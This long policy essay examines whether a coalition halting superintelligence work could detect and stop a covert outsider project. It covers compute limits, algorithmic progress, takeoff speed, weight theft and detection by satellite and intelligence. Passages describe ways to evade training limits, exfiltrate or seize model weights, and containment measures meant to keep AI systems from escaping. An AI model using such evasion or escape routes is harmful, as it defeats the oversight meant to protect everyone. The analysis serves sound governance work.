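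The hardware limit also depends on keeping small clusters apart. A hundred sets of 16 chips could perform 1e24 FLOP in about two weeks if someone could train one model across all of them over ordinary connections. The draft forbids owners from networking their chips or moving them between sites to evade monitoring, and bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

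Outsiders have not agreed to the limits, which matter for them mainly as a trigger for a coalition response. The draft treats unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. The coalition would therefore not have to prove that an outsider had enough compute to succeed, which nobody could settle. But its members could end up threatening a country over a training run smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, and some of them might refuse.

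### Compute that limits on training may miss

Developers also use large amounts of compute outside the initial training of a model. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt tasks many times and adjust it according to the results. In inference, they run a model to answer questions or do work. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so on paper the draft's limits cover it. But reinforcement learning is hard to separate from inference in practice, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts.

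Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips through slow cables to hinder training, which needs much faster links than inference does with 2025 algorithms. But a cheating developer could plausibly generate the model's attempts at training tasks on these chips, where the work would look to inspectors like an ordinary AI service, and update the model on a small number of chips with fast links.

Inference can also make an existing model more capable without changing it. OpenAI's o-series, beginning in 2024, showed that models solve harder problems when they reason longer before answering. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that large training runs may become less necessary. Their draft does not regulate prompting or other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so a user could improve results that way without a breach. In August 2025, they thought existing models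 were not obviously capable enough for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer, but they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before a halt.

One argument that training limits will stay effective comes from a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, who points out that GPT-type models acquire lasting knowledge only through large training runs, so those runs will stay important as long as that design does. But the brain learns continually, in short cycles. An AI that did the same might never do a single run large enough to cross a limit, although its total compute could still be large.

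Once an outsider had a capable model, its inference compute would determine how much work its AI could do. With 10,000 chips, it could run about 50,000 human-level systems at human speed if each needed 1e14 FLOP per second, as Byrnes estimates, but only about 17 if each needed the Metaculus figure of 3e17. The same chips could therefore supply a large research workforce or only a small team, depending on which estimate is right.

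### How fast the requirement falls

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 9e24 FLOP to train would take 1e24 two years later, which is MIRI's limit. After about seven years, sixteen unmonitored chips could match the largest published run with a year's work. Scher and colleagues therefore consider a limit on compute insufficient without a limit on research. If research were not limited, the compute limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary home computers.

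Estimates of the rate vary widely. Another central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement. For developers catching up with a capability others already have, estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold. Those higher rates depend on having a leader to copy, so they apply while an outsider is catching up to the frozen frontier, and there is little reason to expect them to hold beyond it.

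In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes calls the account of a long series of efficiency gains in language models somewhat misleading. To the extent that the account is true, he attributes the gains to those models' dependence on data and compute, which he does not expect brain-like AI to share.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, which would give plenty of warning that the limits were becoming too loose.

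A ban on research in member states would slow an outsider down by removing most of the advances it now gets from other people's work. The threefold rate comes from many thousands of people who read each other's papers and have large numbers of chips for experiments. MIRI's draft would also forbid members to publish banned research, so outsiders would get no new papers from them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. A country that could recruit only a few dozen such people would have to make its own discoveries with a small fraction of the field's current talent and experimental compute.

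No country is in that position, so nobody has measured the rate one could sustain. About 1.2x a year is plausible for a small, isolated programme, but it is an assumption. The rate could be higher, since the outsider would inherit years of published ideas that nobody had fully used, researchers might leak their work or emigrate, and AI systems could do some of the research. If China were the outsider, it would keep its large research community, and its rate might stay close to the current one.

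### An outsider with 10,000 chips

Suppose a country outside the coalition holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost around $300 million, which many governments could afford. Used half the time, they would perform about 1.6e26 FLOP a year, so repeating the largest published training run would take a little over three years.

If superintelligence needs 1e28 FLOP with today's algorithms, the outsider would have to train for about 63 years if algorithms didn't improve. If its efficiency tripled every year, then after 3.8 years it would need only one more year of training. If its efficiency improved 1.2x a year, reaching that point would take 23 years. The table gives the same calculation for other compute requirements.

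| FLOP needed with today's algorithms | Years to close the gap at 1.2x | At 3x | At 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | none | none | none |
| 1e27 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1e28 | 23 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 1e30 | 48 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

An outsider making slow progress could start training before the gap closes. At 1.2x and 1e28, it would finish soonest, in year 19, by waiting about 13 years and then training for five and a half. This assumes that the chips last, but many would not.

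In the first row, the outsider could complete the required 1e26 FLOP in less than eight months. Companies have already carried out larger runs without producing a superintelligence, so this case requires a method that nobody has found, or at least nobody has applied at that scale. The outsider would already have enough chips, so denying it more would not help, but the ban on research would reduce its chance of learning the method from somebody else.

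The columns matter as much as the rows, which differ greatly. MIRI writes that an outsider's algorithmic progress could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but that a country with few chips would need many years of research to do this. That fits the 1.2x column. At 3x, an outsider with 10,000 chips could build a 1e28 system in under five years, including training, so a halt meant to last decades would have to stop the outsider by other means.

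The rate of improvement also determines how much the coalition gains by denying chips. Holding the outsider to 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would gain the coalition about two years if the outsider improved at 3x a year, and nearly 13 years at 1.2x. Export controls and the research ban thus strengthen each other, and a coalition that enforced only the export controls would lose most of their benefit. A sudden advance would upset the slow case most. An outsider improving at 1.2x a year would cut its wait for the 1e28 system from 23 years to 12 if it found a single improvement as large as the transformer.

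## How quickly could an outsider cover the final stretch?

The length of the final stretch depends mainly on whether AI systems can take over the research that improves AI. If they can, and each improvement brings the next one sooner, the stretch could last months. If AI only assists human researchers, it could last many years, especially for a country with few chips.

### How AI research could speed itself up

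In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, rather than just a single program rewriting its own code. The process counts as self-improvement if the gains from one round make the organisation better able to make gains in the next.

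When researchers at an AI company find a better algorithm, they can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas, so the researchers find the next algorithm sooner. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more effort.

Which force is stronger depends on the return to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. If that produces more than one doubling of efficiency, progress accelerates without any new chips or people. If it produces exactly one, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it produces less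 than one, progress slows.

The table shows how much this number matters, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and that twice the effort means twice the speed. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, somewhat more than the 700-fold gain since 2019 in training a model to the level of GPT-2. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain would be enough for superintelligence.

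| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for ten doublings | Time for the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 26 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 3 months |

In the last row, a coalition that recognised the takeoff halfway through would have three months left. In a published model by Gan, the second half of the progress in an 18-month takeoff similarly takes about three months. A strong feedback loop therefore shortens the final stretch and moves most of the visible progress to the end, when there is least time to act on it.

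### Can software drive a takeoff by itself?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for Forethought in 2025 that software improvements could drive a takeoff without new hardware. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it. Past software gains have not been self-sustaining, but people made them. Once AI does the research, better software also means more and better researchers, and Eth and Davidson think this could be enough to overcome diminishing returns.

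How far such a takeoff could go depends on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated this limit by interviewing people about how software might surpass the brain's efficiency. In a discussion of their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulation allowed, and that they should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also give more weight to takeoffs that stall early.

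The main counterargument is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If progress depends on the results of experiments, a laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no new chips would have them waiting their turn to run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. Better algorithms do reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, so a fixed stock of chips would allow more experiments over time. That helps less if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments at the largest scale.

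AI may also speed up only part of the work. It is best at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that, and the parts of the work that AI can't improve then limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other things. Such a system would not be superintelligent, but it might discover methods that made it more generally capable, such as a way to learn efficiently from few examples.

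### What the 2026 evidence shows

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. A return of 1 is the borderline between a takeoff that speeds up and one that slows down. The estimate is rough, and it determines which one happens only if AI does all of the research.

They calculate how much a better model must currently add to research for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has been worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency (a return of 1), a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, so each point would have to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching models made its research 15% more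 productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, and the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over those 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since staff were estimating their own productivity and research needs more than labour. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

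Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. They use Ho and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain per year, but a 2026 estimate covering the whole development process puts the rate at tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they measured. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than they assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

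Other measurements show AI contributing more, but not a takeoff. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers and found that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. The company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging tasks.

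In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude as leading 26% of its AI research under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that these findings are compatible because AI can do a growing share of the work without starting a self-sustaining process.

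Even so, several people close to the work think a turning point is near. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI companies were beginning to see recursive self-improvement. The magazine Exame reported that a paper published that month by 22 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. These forecasts come from people who already expected rapid progress. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and a panel of forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

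### The same loop with few chips

All these measurements come from companies with enormous amounts of hardware. An outsider with a hundredth of a leading laboratory's chips could run only a hundredth as many AI researchers. On the assumptions in the table, its first doubling of efficiency would take 50 years instead of six months. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers try many of the same ideas, so a hundred times as many don't make progress a hundred times as fast. If speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the outsider would work a tenth as fast, and its first doubling would take five years.

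A high return to research does little to change this, because it speeds up later doublings and the outsider would have to get through the slow early ones first. Its human researchers would help most during those early doublings, when it has few AI researchers. China, with about a sixteenth of American computing power, would be much better placed than a small country. By the square-root rule, it would work a quarter as fast as the United States, and its first doubling would take two years.

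Experiments would also take up most of the outsider's computing power. If an outsider with 10,000 chips spent 90% of its computing power on experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about 31 years instead of three to repeat the largest published training run. It could experiment less if it relied on other people's research, but there might be none beyond the frozen frontier.

Some improvements might not work at the outsider's scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues use, found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only a developer that kept using more compute, and an outsider with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall. But the pattern may reflect what companies chose to look for. They have been building ever larger data centres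 and so had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale, while an outsider would have good reason to look for ones that suit a small number of chips.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long a takeoff would take with little compute by considering a Chinese or American project that cheats on Plan A. It expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of all existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, a government that trained a military AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival could resist. This is the group's best guess, and it would no longer hold if somebody found a much more efficient algorithm. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find one if they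 can keep publishing freely. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

### Where the coalition stops

MIRI would freeze the frontier before AI can automate AI research, and Plan A would freeze it afterwards. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for that automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. An outsider starting from MIRI's frozen frontier would therefore have to make several years' worth of progress before AI could fully automate its research. The experts also assumed that a whole industry would be at work, and companies have been increasing the compute in their training runs four- to fivefold a year. An outsider with a fixed number of chips and no new papers to read would take much longer.

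A later halt would freeze the frontier at a higher level of capability. Anthropic rated Claude as leading almost none of its research when Scher and colleagues published their draft, and about a quarter by August 2026. If the coalition froze the frontier today, an outsider that obtained the best models would start with a useful research assistant. That is some way from automated research, but the gap has narrowed while governments have been discussing whether to act.

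Plan A would let AI improve until it matches the best human experts, under a ceiling that the US and China raise together. Billions of these systems would then work on alignment during the pause. By that point AI could do AI research as well as any person, and only the agreement would hold back the feedback loop of AI improving AI. An outsider that reached this frontier would be at the start of the takeoff and would need only enough chips to proceed.

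An outsider might also get there quickly. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models so people can check whether the work is safe, and he wants other companies and countries to catch up so no small group holds all the power. Rodriguez and Cox report his view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That protects Plan A while the ceiling is rising, but during the pause the open projects stop advancing and a covert one can gain on them.

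The plan's supporters accept a higher frozen frontier because they see a halt as temporary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they think people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. Alexander expects the deal to collapse eventually, as arms control treaties have, so he wants the best possible AI researchers working on alignment while it lasts. MIRI's lower ceiling gives the coalition a longer final stretch but leaves most of the alignment research to people and weaker systems.

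Plan A would also let the world's stock of chips keep growing. Davidson, whose criticism appears in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls these chips "dry tinder" because a government could quickly turn them to AI research if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo concedes that a renewed race could begin with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as the old one. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. An alternative is to limit chips more tightly and algorithms less. This would be easier to enforce and would leave a defector with less hardware, but it would let outsiders benefit from better algorithms.

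### Stealing a frozen model

An outsider that stole a frontier model would cut its catch-up time to almost nothing. A model's weights are a file that can be copied, and a model the size of Kimi K3, about 2.8 terabytes, would fit on a single portable drive. The coalition would have to guard every copy for as long as the halt lasts, because one successful theft is enough.

How much a stolen model helps the outsider depends on how capable frontier models were when development was halted. If the outsider stole a model under a MIRI-style halt, it would save the time and compute needed to train one and gain a better assistant than open models provide, but it would still need to do the research that leads to automation. If it stole a top-expert model under Plan A, it would gain a research workforce as large as its chips could run.

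Plan A has the more elaborate defences. The AI systems would run only in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Guards would search people at the door for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious activity. These measures are meant to keep AI systems from escaping, but they would also stop a human thief. Sending out 2.8 terabytes over 20 years takes about 35 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s. A data centre that answers questions for the whole world sends out far more than that, so the coalition would have to slow the connections to the machines that store the weights or check everything that leaves.

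Seizure is a more serious danger than smuggling. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their own territory as a reward for joining. A government that left the agreement could send soldiers into one and take the chips and the model, which would solve both problems that otherwise slow an outsider down. The coalition could prevent this by destroying the data centre, but it would have to do so inside the country that had just defected, before anyone there copied the weights. The coalition could avoid the problem by keeping the strongest models out of countries it didn't trust, but this would somewhat weaken the incentive to join.

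Deleting the most capable models would completely prevent their theft, but members would lose the models' benefits and the coalition would lose the systems it needed to resume quickly.

### A takeoff of months or of years

In the invented example from the start, the coalition shut the project down in month 18, and the outsider needed 24 months to catch up. The table varies the length of the final stretch and adds a case where the outsider steals the frozen model on the first day.

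| Final stretch | Outsider catches up in 24 months | Outsider steals the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | stopped with 12 months to spare | succeeds 12 months before the response |
| 18 months | stopped with 24 months to spare | the response comes just as it succeeds |
| 4 years | stopped with 54 months to spare | stopped with 30 months to spare |

If the final stretch takes six months, the coalition's safety depends entirely on the catch-up time, and a single theft can eliminate that time. If it takes four years, the coalition still has time to act after a theft. A slow takeoff also gives the coalition time to correct a mistake, for example by trying sanctions for a year before it considers force.

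Takeoff speed matters as much if the coalition responds by resuming its own programme, because having more chips helps only if the coalition has time to use them. In the example, it needs 17 months to detect the project, decide and restart. If the thief's final stretch took six months, the coalition would restart 11 months after the thief had finished. If the final stretch took four years, the coalition would have 31 months left, and at ten times the thief's speed it would need only about five of them.

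The same number of chips could also lead to a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on who had them. A superpower that broke out of the halt with hundreds of thousands of chips and a top-expert model might cover the final stretch in months, while a small country with the same model and 10,000 chips might need many years. A coalition that prepared only for small outsiders could reasonably plan on years of warning. It would have to plan on months of warning for its own leading members, and for China if China stayed out.

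## How long would an outsider's project go unnoticed?

A halt coalition can watch outsiders less closely than its own members. Members declare their chips, admit inspectors and have to answer questions about suspicious sites within days. An outsider doesn't have to do any of this, and it can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and withhold its electricity records. The coalition would have to rely on what it can learn without the outsider's permission, from records of chip sales, satellite images, intercepted communications, spies and defectors.

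MIRI's draft agreement leaves the search for outsiders' projects to national governments. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the agreement its own spy service. They expected governments to spy on outsiders anyway, because a superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member. An office in the agreement's technical body would combine the governments' findings and keep them confidential. But a leak could expose a spy or show how good a satellite's cameras are, so a government that didn't trust the office might withhold what it found. One member might therefore know about a project for months before the rest of the coalition did.

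### What a project reveals at each stage

The earliest physical sign is usually the purchase of chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records show where most of the chips went. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests also using customs data to follow the main components across borders.

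Records are much less useful once chips leave the legal market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the true number is very uncertain. Still, the coalition would get its longest warning if an outsider tried to buy thousands of chips during a halt, because the outsider would then have to house the chips and train on them. If the outsider had bought the chips before the halt, the coalition would not get this warning.

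The project could next be noticed during construction. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site that size needs transmission lines, substations and large cooling plants, all of which show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses such images as an independent check on construction. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's public map, which tracks the growth of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI estimates the site's power at 691 megawatts, based on land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment. An outsider would be unlikely to publish its permits, so foreign analysts would have less evidence to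 work with.

Analysts who spotted a new site when construction began would have at least four months before it was finished, which is how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A gigawatt site would take about a year. But if a data centre was already running when the halt began, there would be no construction to spot.

Hiring could be an early sign of a project, since a country can recruit researchers before it owns any chips. In a post about cheating by member states, a MIRI researcher guessed that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Intelligence agencies could track 500 people, and they would notice if a dozen moved to the same country. They could not track the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or students whom an outsider trained at home.

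Training is the last stage and the hardest to detect. Foreign observers may be able to tell that a data centre is drawing power, but running an existing model for customers draws power too. If the coalition waited for signs of training, it would have no time to enforce MIRI's limit on training runs, which 10,000 chips can reach in a little over two days. It might still have time to prevent a superintelligence, which would probably take years to train on the same chips.

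Spies and defectors can reveal a project at any stage, and they may be the only source that can say what it is for. Scher and colleagues point out that even a tightly compartmentalised state project involves many people, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. Their draft would offer such people asylum. A 1949 American law set a precedent by letting the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible and ready within a year. But the coalition can't control when somebody talks, so it could get years of warning or none.

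### How much the coalition would find

MIRI's draft includes a timetable for locating existing chips. Authorities would start with the largest sites, which are the easiest to find and could break the training limits soonest. Because a few facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, most of the chips would be monitored almost immediately, but finding the small clusters would take two years. The table compares this timetable with Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of what observers could find from outside if nobody were trying to hide it.

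| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | MIRI's deadline in member states | Detectable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | day 1 | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | day 1 | mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | day 10 | much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | day 100 | hardly |

The deadlines depend on owners reporting their chips, sellers opening their books and inspectors being able to enter any building they suspect. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to be tracking large clusters before the agreement starts. None of the deadlines would apply to an outsider. The coalition would have only the last column, and some of the methods behind it also need permission. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aerial photography requires access to airspace and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's help, which leaves satellites as the main physical method that works on an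 uncooperative state.

Their threshold of 10,000 chips comes from one open-source analysis, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Smaller or more dispersed projects produce weaker signals of nearly every kind, since they buy less, build less and employ fewer people who might talk.

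Other estimates concern the number of chips that would escape monitoring altogether. The MIRI researcher guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stressed that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A reader who quotes this estimate in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One of the project's researchers replied that this number does not yet allow for the chance of detection.

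These ranges include both harmless and very dangerous amounts. If superintelligence took 1e28 FLOP, training would take 63 years on 10,000 chips, about 15 months on 500,000 and about five months on 1.5 million, provided that all the chips could work on one run. Better algorithms would shorten all three times. The MIRI researcher thinks the number of unmonitored chips would probably be too low to matter much, but that depends on which end of his range is right.

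All these estimates also concern how much the coalition would miss. The condition depends on how long it would take to find a project in a country that refuses to cooperate, and none of the estimates gives that. A large new data centre could take a few months to find, because construction shows in satellite images. If the project used a small site or one that was already known, the coalition could be waiting for a defector, and nobody can put a limit on how long that would take.

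### Noticing a project and recognising it as dangerous

Even with a list of an outsider's data centres, the coalition would not know which of them, if any, was working towards superintelligence. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that cryptocurrency mines and some factories use electricity in the same steady way. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site in a member state and check what its chips were doing. Without such inspections, a site full of AI chips in an outsider could belong to a bank, a hospital network or a weapons laboratory, and even a truthful government would struggle to prove which.

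Under the training limit in MIRI's draft, the coalition doesn't have to judge how dangerous a particular model is, but someone still has to find out how large a training run is. A satellite image doesn't show that, because the same 10,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions for a year or to exceed the limit in a weekend of training.

AI capability also grows gradually. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the main arguments for and against a proposal that great powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt, without endorsing all of them. One objection is that no single event makes an AI project dangerous enough to attack, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Even the most obvious candidate, AI starting to speed up its own development, happens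 gradually. A country could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify a response.

He replies that a threat can deter without an exact line, as Russia is deterred from sending aircraft into NATO airspace although nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down. He adds that a state can show its limits gradually, by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before escalating.

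Both replies are about influencing a rival, and they work better for that than for warning a coalition that it is running out of time. Uncertainty about exactly where the line is may well make an outsider cautious, but a coalition with the same uncertainty still has to decide whether this month's evidence is worse than last month's, and its members may disagree. Delaney also argues that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably be slow enough for a rival to notice, unless a breakthrough caused a sudden jump. His example is China watching American companies, whose security he expects to be too weak to keep Chinese spies out. A secret state laboratory might be harder to penetrate. He adds that Chinese leaders who doubted that language models could lead to superintelligence might be surprised even while following American progress.

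Algorithmic advances are the hardest kind of progress to notice. The MIRI researcher cites early research on recent AI innovations, which found that developers had tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. An outsider could therefore make much of its progress on equipment that fits in an office and wouldn't show up in satellite images. It might need larger experiments to confirm that an idea still works at scale, which would give the coalition another chance to notice.

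*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, sorted into four groups. Two of the groups, monitoring declared organisations and checking the use of declared chips, depend on a state having declared something. That leaves methods for exposing covert projects and general efforts to stop knowledge from spreading.

A long halt makes the problem worse, because the coalition stops learning what is possible. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, argues for stopping early because AI development is like driving towards a cliff edge in fog. After the coalition has stopped, it is just as uncertain about how close an outsider is to the edge. Some people have suggested a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert one might have, to estimate how far such a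 project could have got. Scher, a MIRI researcher, has mixed feelings about this. It resembles the tests in which a company hires hackers to attack its own network, but the coalition would be doing some of the research it had banned, and could produce the advances that the halt was meant to prevent.

### Six years at Al Kibar

Syria's secret nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, shows how long it can take to detect a hidden project and respond to it. Construction began in 2001, according to American intelligence officials who briefed reporters in April 2008. Analysts noticed the building in satellite images before they knew what it was. In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained photographs taken inside it, which showed a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, when American officials believed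 the reactor was close to starting up. Detection therefore took about six years, and deciding and acting took around five months.

Syria was only partly an outsider, since it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors already visited a small research reactor that it had declared. Governments still disagreed after seeing the photographs. President George W. Bush later wrote that his intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and he declined to attack it. Israel had the same photographs and regarded the reactor as an intolerable threat.

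In some ways an AI project would be easier to find than the reactor. The reactor building covered roughly 2,200 square metres, about the area Koopmanschap and Barten allow for 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size would need unusually large cooling equipment for its footprint, and a steady supply of advanced chips to maintain its computing power for decades.

An AI project would be harder to recognise than a reactor. Photographs of a reactor core settled what the Syrians had built, but photographs from inside a data centre would show the same racks of chips whether they were running a chatbot or training its successor. A reactor also has to start up before it can make plutonium, which gave the Israelis a date to work towards. An AI project has no equivalent date, and much of its work may take place in offices that nobody would think to photograph.

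Whether a lag of six years is too long depends on how fast the outsider's algorithms improve. With 10,000 chips and efficiency improving 1.2-fold a year, the outsider in the earlier calculation needed about 19 years to train a 1e28 FLOP system, so the coalition would find the project about 13 years before it finished. If efficiency tripled every year, the outsider would finish in less than five years, more than a year before the coalition found the project.

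## What could the coalition do in time?

In 1961, diplomats discussing a ban on nuclear tests were arguing mostly about how to catch violators. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts his warning that even near-certain detection would not deter a state that expected to talk the other side out of reacting, evade the penalties or put up with them.

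An AI outsider has promised nothing, so the coalition could not accuse it of breaking its word. Otherwise the coalition faces the problem Iklé described. Governments have to agree on what they have found, choose a response and carry it out, and the outsider keeps working in the meantime.

A year earlier, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had listed four consequences that a violator might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected little of world opinion because its memory is short. He also doubted that restorative measures would deter anyone, because a violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if somebody does.

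The coalition could resume its own AI development to restore the balance, but if it threatened nothing more, an outsider would have little to lose by trying to reach superintelligence. Stopping the outsider would go further, but it would take longer to organise and be more likely to start a war.

### Agreeing on the finding

Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation would have to seem authoritative and impartial to the public. Roberts thought that by 2001 the United States had lost much of that credibility. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allies did not believe it. The Clinton administration had bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and failed to persuade critics that the plant was making weapons. Roberts also suspected that some governments found it more convenient to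 dispute the evidence than to join the penalties.

Governments are also slow to act on violations that do not threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach of it, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A superintelligence would threaten every state, but that only helps if every government believes it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible world in which one of the two leading powers is fairly confident that any superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to pause. If both saw the same satellite images, the first might want to act at once and the second might want another six months of evidence.

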